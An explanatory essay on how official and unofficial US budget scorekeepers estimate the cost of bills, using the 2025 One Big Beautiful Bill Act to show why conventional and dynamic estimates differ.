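# Competing budget estimators and the case for more than one checker of AI advice

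## What is an official budget score, and what does it decide?

Before the United States Congress votes on a major tax or spending bill, public agencies usually estimate how the bill would affect the federal budget. Most members of Congress cannot check such an estimate because they lack the tax records and models, so they rely on people who have both and must judge whether to trust them. Officials who take advice from AI systems are now in much the same position. Congress has faced its version of the problem for half a century, so its record is long enough to learn from.

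### The four official scorekeepers

A score is an estimate of how a bill would change government revenue, spending and deficits over a set period, usually ten years. Sarin, in *Broken Budgeting*, names four official scorekeepers. Two work for Congress: the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT). The other two, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Treasury's Office of Tax Analysis, belong to the executive branch. (Sarin is a law professor who has worked at the Treasury and helps to lead the Budget Lab at Yale, one of several bodies outside government that publish estimates of their own.)

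OMB draws up the President's budget and tries to get it carried out. Until 1974 it was the only budget institution in Washington, so Congress depended on it for figures. Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget*, an interview with Douglas Holtz-Eakin, CBO's director from 2003 to 2005, traces the end of this dependence to President Nixon's refusal to spend money that Congress had appropriated. The dispute went to the Supreme Court, and Congress decided that it wanted budget numbers that did not come from the White House. The Budget Act of 1974 created CBO and the Budget Committees of the two chambers. CBO began as a second opinion, and its *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* still presents the agency as an alternative to OMB.

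CBO is independent of the President but much less so of Congress. Under the U.S. Code's chapter *Congressional Budget Office* (2024), the Speaker of the House and the President pro tempore of the Senate appoint the director for a four-year term, and either chamber can remove the director by resolution. CBO's primary duty is to the Budget Committees. It must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and CBO (2026) counted 779 published cost estimates for 2025, with another 270 in preparation at the end of the year. It makes no policy recommendations. Holtz-Eakin credits the first director, Alice Rivlin, with that practice and with the decision that CBO should have its own economic forecast.

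Tax bills go to the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), which has members from both chambers and a nonpartisan staff. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has to use JCT's revenue figures for income, estate and gift, excise and payroll taxes. JCT's staff run large samples of confidential tax returns through microsimulation models, which apply tax rules to each record and add up the results. Any member can ask for an estimate, and the answer stays confidential unless the member releases it. JCT's *Overview of Revenue Estimating Responsibilities* reports 2,328 requests for 2022 and a record 8,612 for 2013, so most of this work never reaches the public. The Treasury's Office of Tax Analysis does similar work, and the Heritage Foundation's *A Closer Look at Revenue Estimating* describes it as a parallel agency to JCT.

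### One tax cut, four scores

An invented example shows how much a score depends on the method. Suppose that at a tax rate of 20 percent, people would make $100 billion in profit each year from selling assets, and the government would collect $20 billion. A temporary law has lowered the rate to 18 percent through the end of this year, and a new bill would make the lower rate permanent.

An estimator measures the bill against a projection called a baseline. In a current-law baseline, expiring provisions end on schedule and the rate returns to 20 percent, while in a current-policy baseline they continue and the rate stays at 18 percent. The estimator also needs a budget window, the years that the score covers. With a ten-year window, the current-law baseline contains $200 billion of revenue, and the score leaves out any cost of the tax cut after year ten.

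Applying the 18 percent rate to the same $100 billion a year gives a cost of $20 billion over the decade. A conventional official estimate also includes people's direct responses to the policy but holds the size of the economy fixed. People sell assets more readily when the tax on selling is lower, so suppose their taxable profits rise to $105 billion a year. Revenue over ten years is then $189 billion, and the conventional score is a cost of $11 billion.

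A dynamic estimate also counts a policy's effects on the whole economy and how those effects change the budget. The tax cut may encourage saving and investment, and it may raise private spending when the economy has unused capacity. It also makes the government borrow more, which can push up interest rates and reduce private investment, an effect called crowding out. If these effects together bring in an extra $2 billion, the dynamic score is a cost of $9 billion.

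| Method | Revenue without the bill | Revenue with the bill | Ten-year score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response at all, current-law baseline | $200 billion | $180 billion | costs $20 billion |
| Conventional, current-law baseline | $200 billion | $189 billion | costs $11 billion |
| Dynamic, current-law baseline | $200 billion | $191 billion | costs $9 billion |
| Conventional, current-policy baseline | $189 billion | $189 billion | zero |

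Two estimators could agree on every fact about taxpayers and still publish $11 billion and zero.

CBO and JCT measure bills against current law, but the rules treat expiring tax cuts and spending programs differently. *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* (Lynch and Gravelle, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that CBO must assume that temporary tax cuts end on schedule, but that an expiring mandatory spending program continues if it costs more than $50 million in the current year. Extending a tax cut therefore scores as a cost, while extending a program of that size does not.

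The choice between conventional and dynamic estimates also matters, at least for large bills. JCT put the cost of the 2017 tax law at $1.436 trillion conventionally and $1.071 trillion after counting economic feedback, about a quarter less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Issues in Tax Reform* (2025). Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams observe in *Dynamic Scoring* (2024) that official estimates nevertheless leave out such effects by design. CBO explains that most bills are too small to affect the economy. Opponents of dynamic scoring add that the feedback is too uncertain to rely on, while supporters reply that leaving it out biases Congress against policies meant to encourage growth. The House has at times required dynamic estimates for certain bills, and it reinstated such a rule in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Lynch and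 Gravelle found that until then Congress had used the results only for information, never to decide whether a bill complied with the budget rules.

### One number from a range

Whatever method it uses, the scorekeeper publishes a single figure. Budget resolutions require JCT to do so. In a primer on uncertainty, CBO (2025) describes its figure as the middle of the distribution of likely outcomes. It adds that a score is the difference between what would happen under current law and what would happen under the bill, both of which are uncertain.

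CBO arrives at its middle estimate in different ways for different bills. For a 2023 railway safety bill that would have paid communities for cleaning up spills of hazardous materials, it assumed about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each, expecting most to cost less and a few to cost several times more. After the Supreme Court made the expansion of Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) optional for states in 2012, CBO estimated what share of the affected population would live in states that expanded fully, partly or not at all, rather than trying to predict each state's choice. Sarin's example is President Biden's proposal for universal preschool, which CBO scored at $109 billion over a decade. That number depended on which states would join and how many parents would enroll their children, and Sarin doubts that "right" is the word for it.

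Holtz-Eakin goes further. He told Statecraft that the main purpose of scores is to rank proposals, and that they are not forecasts. The ranking has to be consistent, so that Congress isn't told that bill A costs more than bill B one month and less the next. CBO therefore freezes its baseline after the spring update and keeps scoring against it, even if the economy has since changed and an updated baseline would be more accurate. CBO made an exception in 2020, because it made no sense to score a stimulus bill of about $2.5 trillion against a projection without a recession. Anyone who compares an old score with what later happened has to allow for the frozen baseline, since some of the error comes from CBO's deliberate choice not to update it.

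### What the number decides

Congress sets a ceiling on total spending and a floor for total revenue in a budget resolution. If a bill would breach either limit, a member can raise a point of order, an objection that the bill breaks the chamber's rules. Under the House precedents reproduced in Budget Counsel (2017), the presiding officer is to uphold the objection if enacting the bill would cause the breach. The officer has to rule before the bill is enacted, so the ruling depends on an estimate.

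The score has the most power in reconciliation, a procedure that allows the Senate to pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The budget resolution first sets dollar limits for particular committees. The Congressional Research Service's *S.Con.Res. 33* explains that the resolution the Senate adopted for fiscal year 2026 instructed two committees in each chamber to add no more than $70 billion each to deficits through 2035. For the 2025 tax and spending act, House committees could add up to $3.3 trillion, and the American Action Forum's *CBO's Score of the House-passed One Big Beautiful Bill Act* reports that CBO estimated the House version would add $2.4 trillion.

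The Senate's Byrd rule adds further tests. It excludes provisions that would change neither spending nor revenue, with some exceptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025). It also bars a reconciliation bill from raising deficits after the budget window closes. Holtz-Eakin says CBO's scores "essentially bless the legitimacy of the product".

Pay-as-you-go rules apply once a bill becomes law. Under a 2010 act, OMB records the deficit effects of new laws on a five-year and a ten-year scorecard, and a debit on either one at the end of the session triggers automatic spending cuts. According to OMB's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2025), OMB enters the congressional estimate if the law refers to one, and its own estimate if it does not.

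These rules have force only as long as Congress lets them operate. OMB estimated that the laws of 2025 would add $4.4 trillion to deficits through 2035. *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*, from the non-profit Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), calculates that this would normally have produced a first-year debit of $529 billion and cuts of up to $200 billion. Congress set the requirement aside, so OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) shows no debit for fiscal year 2026 and orders no cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation* notes that laws that increase the deficit often contain a clause keeping their effects off the scorecards.

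Much of the score's influence doesn't come from any rule. Sarin writes that members of Congress often refuse to vote until they have seen the score. She also cites a survey of congressional drafters, who routinely change a bill's text to bring it within a budget target. One of them said that in tax and spending programs "you live and die by the score". Sarin attributes this influence to trust in the scorekeepers' neutrality more than in their accuracy.

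Holtz-Eakin says leaders who claim to be waiting for CBO often just lack the votes and find CBO a convenient excuse. He is probably right that delay alone is weak evidence that scores matter. The rewritten bills are stronger evidence, because a drafter has no reason to rework a provision around a number that nobody will use.

### Certifiers and checkers

A certifier is a body whose verdict has official force, so that a decision depends on it. A checker tests a claim and publishes its finding, which has no official force. CBO is less clearly the certifier of the American budget than it appears, because it calls its cost estimates "advisory only" and says that Congress may use them to enforce budget rules but need not. JCT claims more, saying that its figures are the official estimates for all tax legislation. The U.S. Code requires CBO to use JCT's figures, but the same subsection has the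 Budget Committees determine all estimates for points of order, and House rules let the chair of the House committee supply them.

By law, the Budget Committees certify the score, and CBO and JCT have their role because the committees customarily adopt their numbers. According to the Congressional Research Service, no law requires anyone to use the JCT-CBO score. The custom is strong, but Senate leaders departed from it in 2025, when they relied on the Budget Committee chair's authority to choose a different baseline.

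Whether an estimate counts or only informs depends on the decision, and one organization can produce both kinds. JCT's conventional estimate of a tax bill normally counts under the budget rules, while its dynamic estimate of the same bill has served only to inform members. In reconciliation, the committees normally use CBO's figures. Under pay-as-you-go, OMB fills in the scorecards. When a member of Congress asked whether the 2025 act would trigger automatic cuts, CBO (2025) gave its own estimate but noted that OMB is responsible for the scorecard entries.

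Estimators outside government are always checkers. A bill's sponsors can ignore a checker if they are willing to take the criticism, but they have to meet a certifier's number. That gives them a reason to write the bill to suit the certifier's conventions, or to try to change whose number counts.

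## Who are the unofficial estimators, and how do they produce their numbers?

Universities, think tanks and non-profits produce unofficial cost estimates for many of the bills that CBO and JCT score. CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, told Marketplace (2024) that such groups can take a broader view than CBO and called their work "a useful complement to what we do".

### The four best-known estimators

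The oldest of the four, the Tax Foundation, is a Washington non-profit that has worked on tax policy for more than 80 years. Donations to it are tax-deductible. The Tax Foundation (2026) calls itself nonpartisan and says it wants "tax policies that lead to greater economic growth and opportunity". Most observers place it on the center-right. Unlike CBO, it recommends policies. In *Will the Big Beautiful Bill Lead to an Economic Boom*, its chief economist, McBride, urged Congress to permanently let companies deduct the full cost of their investments immediately, and to recover the revenue by closing loopholes and cutting spending. The Tax Foundation publishes both conventional and dynamic estimates.

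The Tax Policy Center is a joint project of the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution, two Washington research organizations that observers usually place at the center or somewhat to its left. By the early 2000s it was publishing tables showing who bears federal taxes. It uses a microsimulation model similar to those at CBO, JCT and the Treasury to estimate how proposals would change federal revenue and the tax burden at different incomes, according to its *Brief Description of the Tax Model* (2026). Gale, Page and colleagues (2026) acknowledge funding from Arnold Ventures and the California Community Foundation in *One Big Beautiful Bill*, the center's assessment of the 2025 tax and spending act, and state that funders do not determine the center's findings.

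The Penn Wharton Budget Model belongs to the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Its founder, the economist Kent Smetters, joined CBO in 1995 and later worked at the Treasury. He told Wharton Magazine that CBO and JCT "were never set up to look at the major reform", and he recruited two CBO colleagues to build a model that could. Work began in 2015, and the Wharton School (2016) announced the public launch in June 2016, offering the model for free.

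Penn Wharton also tests draft legislation for members of Congress. It keeps this work confidential, as JCT does, until a member cites the analysis. It then publishes the estimate so that nobody can quote only the flattering parts. Its leaders told Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, that six candidates in the 2020 presidential campaign had come to them while designing their plans.

Both parties have had reason to complain about the results. In 2021, Penn Wharton projected that President Biden's reconciliation bill would add almost $500 billion to the deficit, while the White House maintained that it would reduce the debt over time (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *Penn Wharton Budget Model predicts budget reconciliation bill will increase national deficit*, 2021). Four years later, Smetters disputed Republican claims that their bill would lift economic growth to 3 percent a year. Facundo (2023), writing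 in a left-leaning magazine, argued that the institutions that most loudly deny having an agenda are usually the most invested in ideological outcomes, especially self-appointed scorekeepers such as Penn Wharton.

The Budget Lab at Yale, hosted by Yale Law School, is the newest of the four. Sarin, Danny Yagan and Martha Gimbel had all worked on economic policy in the Biden administration, and according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Doing the math on federal policy*, they used to share their frustrations with policymaking. They launched the lab in April 2024. That month, the Ford Foundation approved a $300,000 grant to Yale for estimates of long-term and distributional effects and for "redesigning the current scoring infrastructure".

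The lab exists largely to address a complaint that the ten-year window misses later effects. *Former Biden Administration Economists Launch New Budget Lab*, in The Fiscal Times, quotes Sarin's example of cash assistance to parents. Their children tend to earn more and pay more tax as adults, long after the window has closed. John Ricco, the lab's associate director, described the lab to the Yale Daily News (2024) as "a public good of sorts" that offers timely information on proposals in the news.

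Conservatives see the lab differently. Pinpoint Policy Institute's *Partisan by Design* (2026) calls it a think tank for liberal policymakers and lists the Heising-Simons Foundation and Arnold Ventures, which also supports the Tax Policy Center, among its funders. The Washington Free Beacon's *Yale's 'Nonpartisan' Budget Lab Was Founded By Biden Officials* adds that the lab's staff have given more than $100,000 to Democrats. Sarin has argued that scoring rules work against progressive policies, and she wants the lab to correct for that. The founders' sympathies are fairly clear, but a list of past jobs and donations can't show whether those sympathies affect the numbers.

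### Other estimators

Kyle Pomerleau of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank, publishes his own estimates of tax bills. AEI's Open Source Policy Center (OSPC) developed a family of tax programs whose code anyone can read (OSPC, *TaxModels*). With OSPC's support, DeBacker, Evans and Phillips (2017) connected a model of individual taxpayers to a model of the whole economy.

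The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), which leans left, covers state and local taxes as well as federal ones. It adds home values, rents and vehicle counts to its records to estimate property taxes. PolicyEngine builds open-source software for simulating taxes and benefits, and its survey of the field lists ITEP and the Budget Lab among the institutions that maintain microsimulation models.

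CRFB, the non-profit that calculated the automatic cuts Congress set aside in 2025, mostly compares and extends other people's estimates. It compared the rival estimates of the 2025 bill, and Gale and colleagues used its figures and CBO's to list what each part of the act would cost.

### From tax returns to a conventional estimate

Suppose a bill would raise the top income tax rate from 37 to 40 percent. An estimator first needs to know who would pay the higher rate. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) releases a sample of individual tax returns, called the public use file, after removing or blurring details that might identify someone. The latest file covers 2015 and contains 207,696 records. It gives ages only in broad ranges, and only for some taxpayers. It also merges the 1,124 records with the most extreme amounts into four composite records.

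The composites are a problem for this bill because people with extreme incomes would pay much of the tax. The Tax Policy Center replaces them with several thousand extreme records from the files for 2001 to 2007, scaled to match the composites' totals. It then matches the tax file to a Census Bureau survey, which adds people who don't file returns and shows how married couples' earnings divide between the spouses. The center uses other surveys to assign each household plausible amounts of wealth and spending.

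The files are also old. The Tax Foundation starts from the 2011 file. The Tax Policy Center has built a database from the 2015 file, but in July 2026 its model still ran on one built from the 2006 file.

Estimators have to project old tax returns into future years, a process they call aging. They first increase the dollar amounts on each return in line with forecast growth. Then they adjust the return's weight, the number of real taxpayers it represents, until the totals match national forecasts. A return that showed $50,000 in wages and represented 1,000 taxpayers might become one that shows $70,000 and represents 1,100. The Tax Foundation follows the method of TaxData, one of the AEI center's open-source programs.

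Next, a tax calculator works out the tax on each return under current law and again under the bill. Before any change in behavior, the estimate is

*change in revenue = sum over all returns of weight × (tax under the bill − tax under current law).*

If the top bracket contains $100 billion of income, the higher rate raises $3 billion. The calculators already include some simple choices by taxpayers at this stage, such as taking the standard deduction whenever it saves them more than listing their deductions one by one.

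High earners will probably report less income once the rate goes up, because they have more reason to move income into untaxed forms. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage change in taxable income for each 1 percent change in the share of an extra dollar that the taxpayer keeps. Here that share falls 4.8 percent, from 63 cents to 60. The Tax Foundation uses an elasticity of 0.25 for the top bracket. If we leave out state taxes, which the Tax Foundation also counts, the $100 billion shrinks by about 1.2 percent and the bill raises $2.5 billion.

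A different elasticity would change the answer a lot. *(Un)Conventional Tax Scoring*, an essay that criticizes JCT's secrecy, notes that the academic estimates JCT cites run from 0.1 to 1.0. By the same arithmetic, the bill would raise $2.8 billion at the low end and $1.1 billion at the high end. The Tax Policy Center also starts from 0.25, but only for the top thousandth of taxpayers. It reduces that figure by a fifth for years when the 2017 tax law's limits on deductions apply, because taxpayers then have fewer deductions to use.

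The response is stronger for capital gains, the profits from selling assets, because owners can choose when to sell. The Tax Foundation uses JCT's elasticities, which assume that for each 1 percent increase in the tax rate, taxable gains fall by 1.2 percent in the first year and 0.79 percent in the long run. A small increase in the rate therefore lowers revenue at first and raises it later.

Estimators handle corporate taxes differently because the IRS publishes no comparable file of company returns. The Penn Wharton Budget Model generates synthetic returns from IRS summary tables, and the Tax Foundation models a few representative types of company. The Tax Policy Center uses JCT's estimates of changes in corporate tax when they exist.

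### Models of the whole economy

The Tax Policy Center's tax model leaves out responses that would change the size of the economy, such as people working longer hours. The Tax Foundation and Penn Wharton include these responses but use very different models.

The Tax Foundation's long-run model compares today's economy with the one that would exist if the new tax rules had always applied. It assumes that people work 3 percent more hours when their after-tax pay rises by 10 percent. It also assumes that investors earn the same after-tax return in the long run whatever Congress does. If Congress cuts the corporate tax, the return rises above that level at first, so companies invest more, and the extra capital pushes the return back down. The model then combines capital and labor in a standard formula,

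*Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a),*

where Y is output, K is capital, L is hours worked, A is productivity and *a* is the weight of capital. If *a* is one third, 3 percent more capital raises output by about 1 percent. Higher output means higher incomes, which push some taxpayers into higher brackets. The program therefore sends the new incomes back through the tax calculator and repeats the whole cycle, usually about five times, until the results settle.

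Penn Wharton uses an overlapping-generations model, which simulates households of different ages. New households enter the economy every year, and each one works, saves and eventually dies. Households face health and income risks that they cannot insure against, so they save partly as a precaution.

This detail can change a result in ways that a model with one average worker would miss. According to Penn Wharton Budget Model's *President Trump-Signed Reconciliation Bill (OBBBA)*, the 2025 act's cuts to Medicaid and food assistance would lead lower-paid people to work more because they would have less of a safety net. Some households would work less to qualify for Medicaid again, and higher earners would work slightly less after their tax cut. Total hours would rise over the first decade, but the extra hours would come from people who pay low tax rates. Penn Wharton therefore found that economic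 feedback raised the law's ten-year cost, while the Tax Foundation found that feedback lowered the bill's cost.

The two also disagree about government debt. Penn Wharton's model includes crowding out, and its newest version also assumes that foreign investors buy a smaller share of new debt as total debt grows. In the model, a tax cut that adds to the debt therefore leaves the economy with less capital and lower wages in the long run.

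In the Tax Foundation's model, foreign investors supply as much capital as American companies want at the usual return, so government borrowing does not reduce private investment. A tax cut can raise gross domestic product (GDP), and the debt it creates does not shrink that gain. The debt does lower gross national product (GNP), which measures the income of Americans rather than production in the United States, because foreigners who hold more American debt collect more interest.

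The choice can reverse the sign of the long-run result. McBride's comparison of estimates for the House version of the 2025 bill shows GDP rising by 0.8 percent in the long run under the Tax Foundation's model and falling by 1.5 percent by 2054 under Penn Wharton's, although debt is not the only reason for the gap. McBride objects that Penn Wharton and the Budget Lab, which also projects a long-run fall, rely on strong assumptions about interest rates thirty years from now. That objection is fair, but the Tax Foundation is also making a prediction about those thirty years when it assumes that foreign capital will always arrive at the same return.

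The estimators disagree less here than the GDP figures suggest. The Tax Policy Center's *How do taxes affect the economy in the long run?* explains that government borrowing either displaces private investment or sends more of the income from that investment abroad. Americans can lose in both cases, but only the first loss reduces GDP, so a reader who sees only the Tax Foundation's GDP figure will miss the second.

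Crowding out has critics on both the right and the left. The Tax Foundation published a paper calling it an excuse for not reforming taxes. On the left, the economist Marshall Steinbaum objected when Smetters concluded that a universal basic income would lower GDP no matter how the government paid for it. Steinbaum told The American Prospect that the result depended on assuming that extra income makes people work less and that deficits raise interest rates.

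Penn Wharton also assumes in its long-run projections that a future value-added tax, a broad tax on consumption, will prevent a financial collapse. It considers federal debt unsustainable even without the 2025 act, so without this tax there would be no stable future economy in which to measure the act's effects. The thirty-year figures therefore depend on a tax that Congress has not enacted and may never enact.

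### How much comes from CBO and JCT

In Fox Business' *Inside the CBO score that became ammo for both sides*, Richard Stern of the Heritage Foundation compared the official and unofficial models to cars of the same make with slightly different trim. The documentation supports him, at least for the Tax Foundation and the Tax Policy Center. Both project their tax records forward mainly with CBO's economic forecasts. The Tax Foundation also ties its projection of federal debt to CBO's, and it uses revenue estimates from JCT or the Treasury for some tax breaks on which it has little data. If CBO's wage forecast turns out too high, most outside estimates will share the error.

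Sometimes the official bodies disagree, and an outside estimator has to choose between them. The 2025 act created a deduction for interest on car loans, and the Treasury's estimates of its cost were much lower than JCT's. The Tax Policy Center settled on a figure between the two, closer to the Treasury's, after seeing early data from the tax filing season.

Penn Wharton claims more independence. Smetters told Fox Business that almost every other group starts from CBO's figures, and the article reported that Penn Wharton does not use CBO's baseline. The notes under Penn Wharton's 2025 tables show which figures came from CBO. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The House-Passed Reconciliation Bill (OBBBA)* (2025) uses Penn Wharton's own totals for only two of the eleven committees. CBO supplied the other nine, including the total for the committee responsible for the Medicaid cuts, by far the largest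 saving in the bill. CBO also supplied the figure for interactions between the bill's parts. For the signed law, Penn Wharton produced three of the ten committee totals itself, including those covering Medicaid and food assistance.

| Part of the ten-year cost | House bill | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Committees that Penn Wharton estimated | $3,684 billion | $2,997 billion |
| Other committees and interactions, from CBO | −$989 billion | $215 billion |
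| Total, as published | $2,695 billion | $3,211 billion |

(The second column is off by $1 billion because of rounding.) Even the first row contains some official numbers, because Penn Wharton did not model every tax provision. It filled the gaps with JCT's estimates for the House bill and with figures from CBO and JCT for the signed law. The provisions it did not model reduced the cost of the House bill by $110 billion and the cost of the signed law by $24 billion.

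Smetters's claim may well be true of the parts that Penn Wharton modeled, but not of the published totals. CBO measures spending changes against its own baseline, so any total that includes CBO's estimates partly depends on that baseline. That dependence was large for the House bill, where CBO's figures took almost $1 trillion off the cost, and much smaller for the signed law. Some of the reliance on CBO is also harmless, because an outside model can add little when Congress gives the armed forces a fixed sum.

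### Who can inspect the models?

JCT and the Treasury base their estimates on confidential tax returns, which contain details that the IRS removes from the public file. No outside group has the same access, so none can fully reproduce a JCT score. *(Un)Conventional Tax Scoring* argues that JCT makes this harder by not sharing its methods. JCT's model for individual taxes is written in FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, and JCT's staff calculate many behavioral responses separately and add them to the result afterward. JCT says that its elasticity of taxable income varies with income, but it does not publish the values or, according to the essay, provide them on request.

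The Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) is more open about its economic models. It points readers to published descriptions of them, and the essay acknowledges that JCT has disclosed important parameters, including how strongly people's working hours respond to taxes. For a large bill, though, JCT combines the results of three models using weights it chooses for that bill. It publishes no rule for choosing the weights, so even an outsider who understands each model well can't predict the final number.

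The unofficial estimators are generally more open about their assumptions, though they differ in how much of their code they share. The Tax Foundation and the Tax Policy Center publish their main elasticities, which makes it possible to work through the example of the top tax rate. The programs from AEI's center are open source, as is PolicyEngine's software. The Budget Lab has released the code, data pipeline and assumptions of its tariff tool, according to MGHPCC, a computing center. Penn Wharton was less open in 2025. Smetters told Wharton Magazine that its code was too large for outsiders to download, but that they might be able to run it on Penn Wharton's platform within about a year.

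The essay says JCT's secrecy helped create so many rival groups, and complains that understanding a tax estimate shouldn't take millions of dollars and an army of economists. For now, the rivals have to guess at JCT's assumptions. The Tax Policy Center chose elasticities that closely reproduce an example JCT once published, and it believes its assumptions are broadly similar to JCT's. It may be right, but a close match on one example can't confirm this, because different combinations of elasticities can produce the same total.

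## Why do estimators give different numbers for the same bill?

The House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on May 22, 2025. The bill extended the 2017 tax cuts that were about to expire, added new ones, and offset part of the cost by cutting spending on Medicaid, food assistance and student loans. Six estimators soon published dynamic estimates of its ten-year cost, which ranged from $2.1 trillion to $4.6 trillion. Four expected economic feedback to reduce the cost, and two expected it to increase the cost.

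The figures below are in billions of dollars, cover fiscal years 2025 to 2034, and come from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *How Much Would OBBBA Pay For Itself?* The rows are grouped by what each estimate covers.

| Estimator | Coverage | Conventional cost | Dynamic cost | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCT | Taxes only | 3,819 | 3,716 | saves 103 |
| Tax Policy Center | Taxes only | 3,798 | 3,584 | saves 214 |
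| Tax Foundation | Taxes only | 4,007 | 3,112 | saves 895 |
| AEI (Pomerleau) | Whole bill | 2,416 | 2,060 | saves 356 |
| Penn Wharton | Whole bill | 2,787 | 3,198 | adds 411 |
| Budget Lab at Yale | Whole bill, with interest | 2,677 | 3,538 | adds 861 |
| Penn Wharton | Whole bill, temporary parts made permanent | 4,425 | 4,553 | adds 128 |

(Penn Wharton has published two totals for the House bill as written, $2,695 billion and $2,787 billion. CRFB used the higher one.)

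### Taxes alone or the whole bill

The three conventional estimates that cover only taxes are within $209 billion of one another, or about 5 percent. That is close, given that JCT uses confidential tax returns and the other two use old public samples. The remaining estimators also counted the bill's spending cuts, which CBO valued at $1.3 trillion, so their totals are much lower. Those cuts account for most of the gap between the Tax Foundation's $4.0 trillion and AEI's $2.4 trillion.

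Differences in coverage also distort the percentages people quote. The Tax Foundation's feedback offsets 22 percent of the tax cuts, and AEI's offsets 15 percent of the bill's net cost. CRFB lists 22 and 15 in the same column, which makes the two look much closer than they are, because the Tax Foundation's feedback is two and a half times as large in dollars. Measured on the same base, the Tax Foundation's and AEI's figures are 34 and 15 percent of the net cost, or 22 and 9 percent of the tax cuts.

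The Tax Policy Center's feedback is 6 percent of the tax cuts in CRFB's table. In the center's own account, Page's *House's One Big Beautiful Bill Modestly Boosts Short-Term Growth, Hurts Long-Term Outlook*, it is "less than 10 percent" of the net cost. Both figures are correct, but they are shares of different totals.

Leaving out the spending cuts can change the feedback. JCT's models include crowding out, and for this bill JCT counted only the borrowing that the tax provisions would cause. McBride objects that this ignores about $1.5 trillion of spending cuts, so the models included more debt than the bill would have created.

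### Interest on the debt

The government pays interest on whatever a bill adds to the debt. If the bill also pushes up interest rates, the rest of the debt becomes more expensive too. People got several totals from CBO's June 2025 dynamic estimate of the House bill, depending on how much of this interest they counted.

| What the total includes | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|
| Conventional estimate, no interest | $2.4 trillion |
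| Plus the effects of economic growth | $2.3 trillion |
| Plus the effect of higher rates on debt already in the baseline | $2.8 trillion |
| Plus interest on the bill's own borrowing | $3.4 trillion |

American Action Forum's *CBO's Dynamic Score of the OBBBA* (2025) reported $2.3 trillion and $3.4 trillion, while Fortune (2025) reported $2.8 trillion for the same score.

Counting interest even turns the official economic feedback from a saving into a cost. Growth reduced deficits before interest by $85 billion. But according to CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO*, the economic effects as a whole added $432 billion to the conventional cost of $3.0 trillion with interest. According to American Action Forum, CBO expected the rate on ten-year Treasury notes to rise by only 0.14 percentage points. The federal debt is so large that even this small increase outweighed the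 gain from growth.

Interest also explains Yale's result. McBride reports that Yale found no dynamic effect on deficits before interest, so all of the $861 billion must be interest. Yale expected the ten-year rate to be 0.30 points higher by 2034, about twice CBO's figure, and 1.17 points higher by 2054.

Some of Yale's $861 billion may be ordinary interest on the new borrowing, which the government would owe even if rates never moved, rather than economic feedback. CRFB notes that Yale's estimates include interest, but Yale's conventional figure of $2.7 trillion looks more like the totals that exclude it. If the conventional figure does exclude interest, the $861 billion includes it.

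Without interest, the feedback saves $356 billion in AEI's estimate, $214 billion in the Tax Policy Center's, $103 billion in JCT's, $85 billion in CBO's and roughly nothing in Yale's. The two estimates furthest apart are the Tax Foundation's saving of $895 billion and Penn Wharton's added cost of $411 billion.

### Whose income grows?

Penn Wharton's growth forecast for the first decade was as high as the others'. It expected GDP to be 0.4 percent higher in 2034, as did the Tax Policy Center, and AEI expected the same increase for 2035. But in Penn Wharton's model, the extra work comes from lower-paid people, so it brings in little tax.

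Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The House-Passed Reconciliation Bill* projects that growth would produce no savings until 2033 if the bill's provisions were permanent. CBO also expected people to work more under the law Congress eventually passed, but it attributed most of the increase to lower tax rates. Two estimators can therefore agree about GDP but not about whether growth helps the budget.

### Surprised taxpayers and government debt

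The Tax Foundation's model omits crowding out, but that is probably not the main reason it estimates a large saving in the first ten years.

Of the three models that JCT combines, McBride considers the overlapping-generations model the closest to the Tax Foundation's. In that model, taxpayers expect the 2017 tax cuts to expire, so the extension surprises them and gives them a reason to work more. The model includes some crowding out, yet its estimated increase in GDP averages about 0.7 percent over the decade, only somewhat less than the Tax Foundation's estimate. In JCT's other two models, taxpayers expect Congress to extend the tax cuts to some degree, so the bill changes their behavior less. The average GDP increase across the three models is 0.4 percent.

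JCT's results are hard to interpret, though. It had previously estimated that extending only the individual provisions of the 2017 law would raise GDP by 0.5 percent and revenue by $372 billion. For the 2025 bill's whole tax title, it estimated a revenue gain of $103 billion. McBride suggests several possible reasons, including different assumptions about taxpayers' expectations and the bill's new taxes on foreign-owned companies, but he can't tell which matters.

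Debt matters much more in later decades. Yale expected GDP to be 2.9 percent lower by 2054. The Tax Policy Center expected a decline within 25 years, JCT expected one by the end of the second decade, and Penn Wharton also projected a smaller economy by 2054. The Tax Foundation and AEI projected long-run gains of 0.8 and 0.3 percent. All four estimators that included debt in their long-run projections expected the economy to end up smaller, and both of those that left it out expected it to end up larger. (AEI does count debt in its ten-year estimate.)

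### Temporary provisions and the Senate's version

Several of the House bill's tax breaks were temporary. The deductions for tips, overtime, older people and car-loan interest would end after 2028, and the main tax breaks for business investment after 2029. Penn Wharton estimated the bill twice, once as written and once with these and other temporary provisions made permanent. The permanent version cost $1.6 trillion more over ten years, a larger difference than any between two estimators who covered the same thing. The projected loss of GDP by 2054 grew from 1.5 to 3.6 percent.

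Neither total is wrong. Official scorekeepers have to estimate the bill as written, which is what Congress voted on. But the bill's main purpose was to extend tax cuts that an earlier Congress had also labeled temporary, so Penn Wharton had good reason to calculate the other total.

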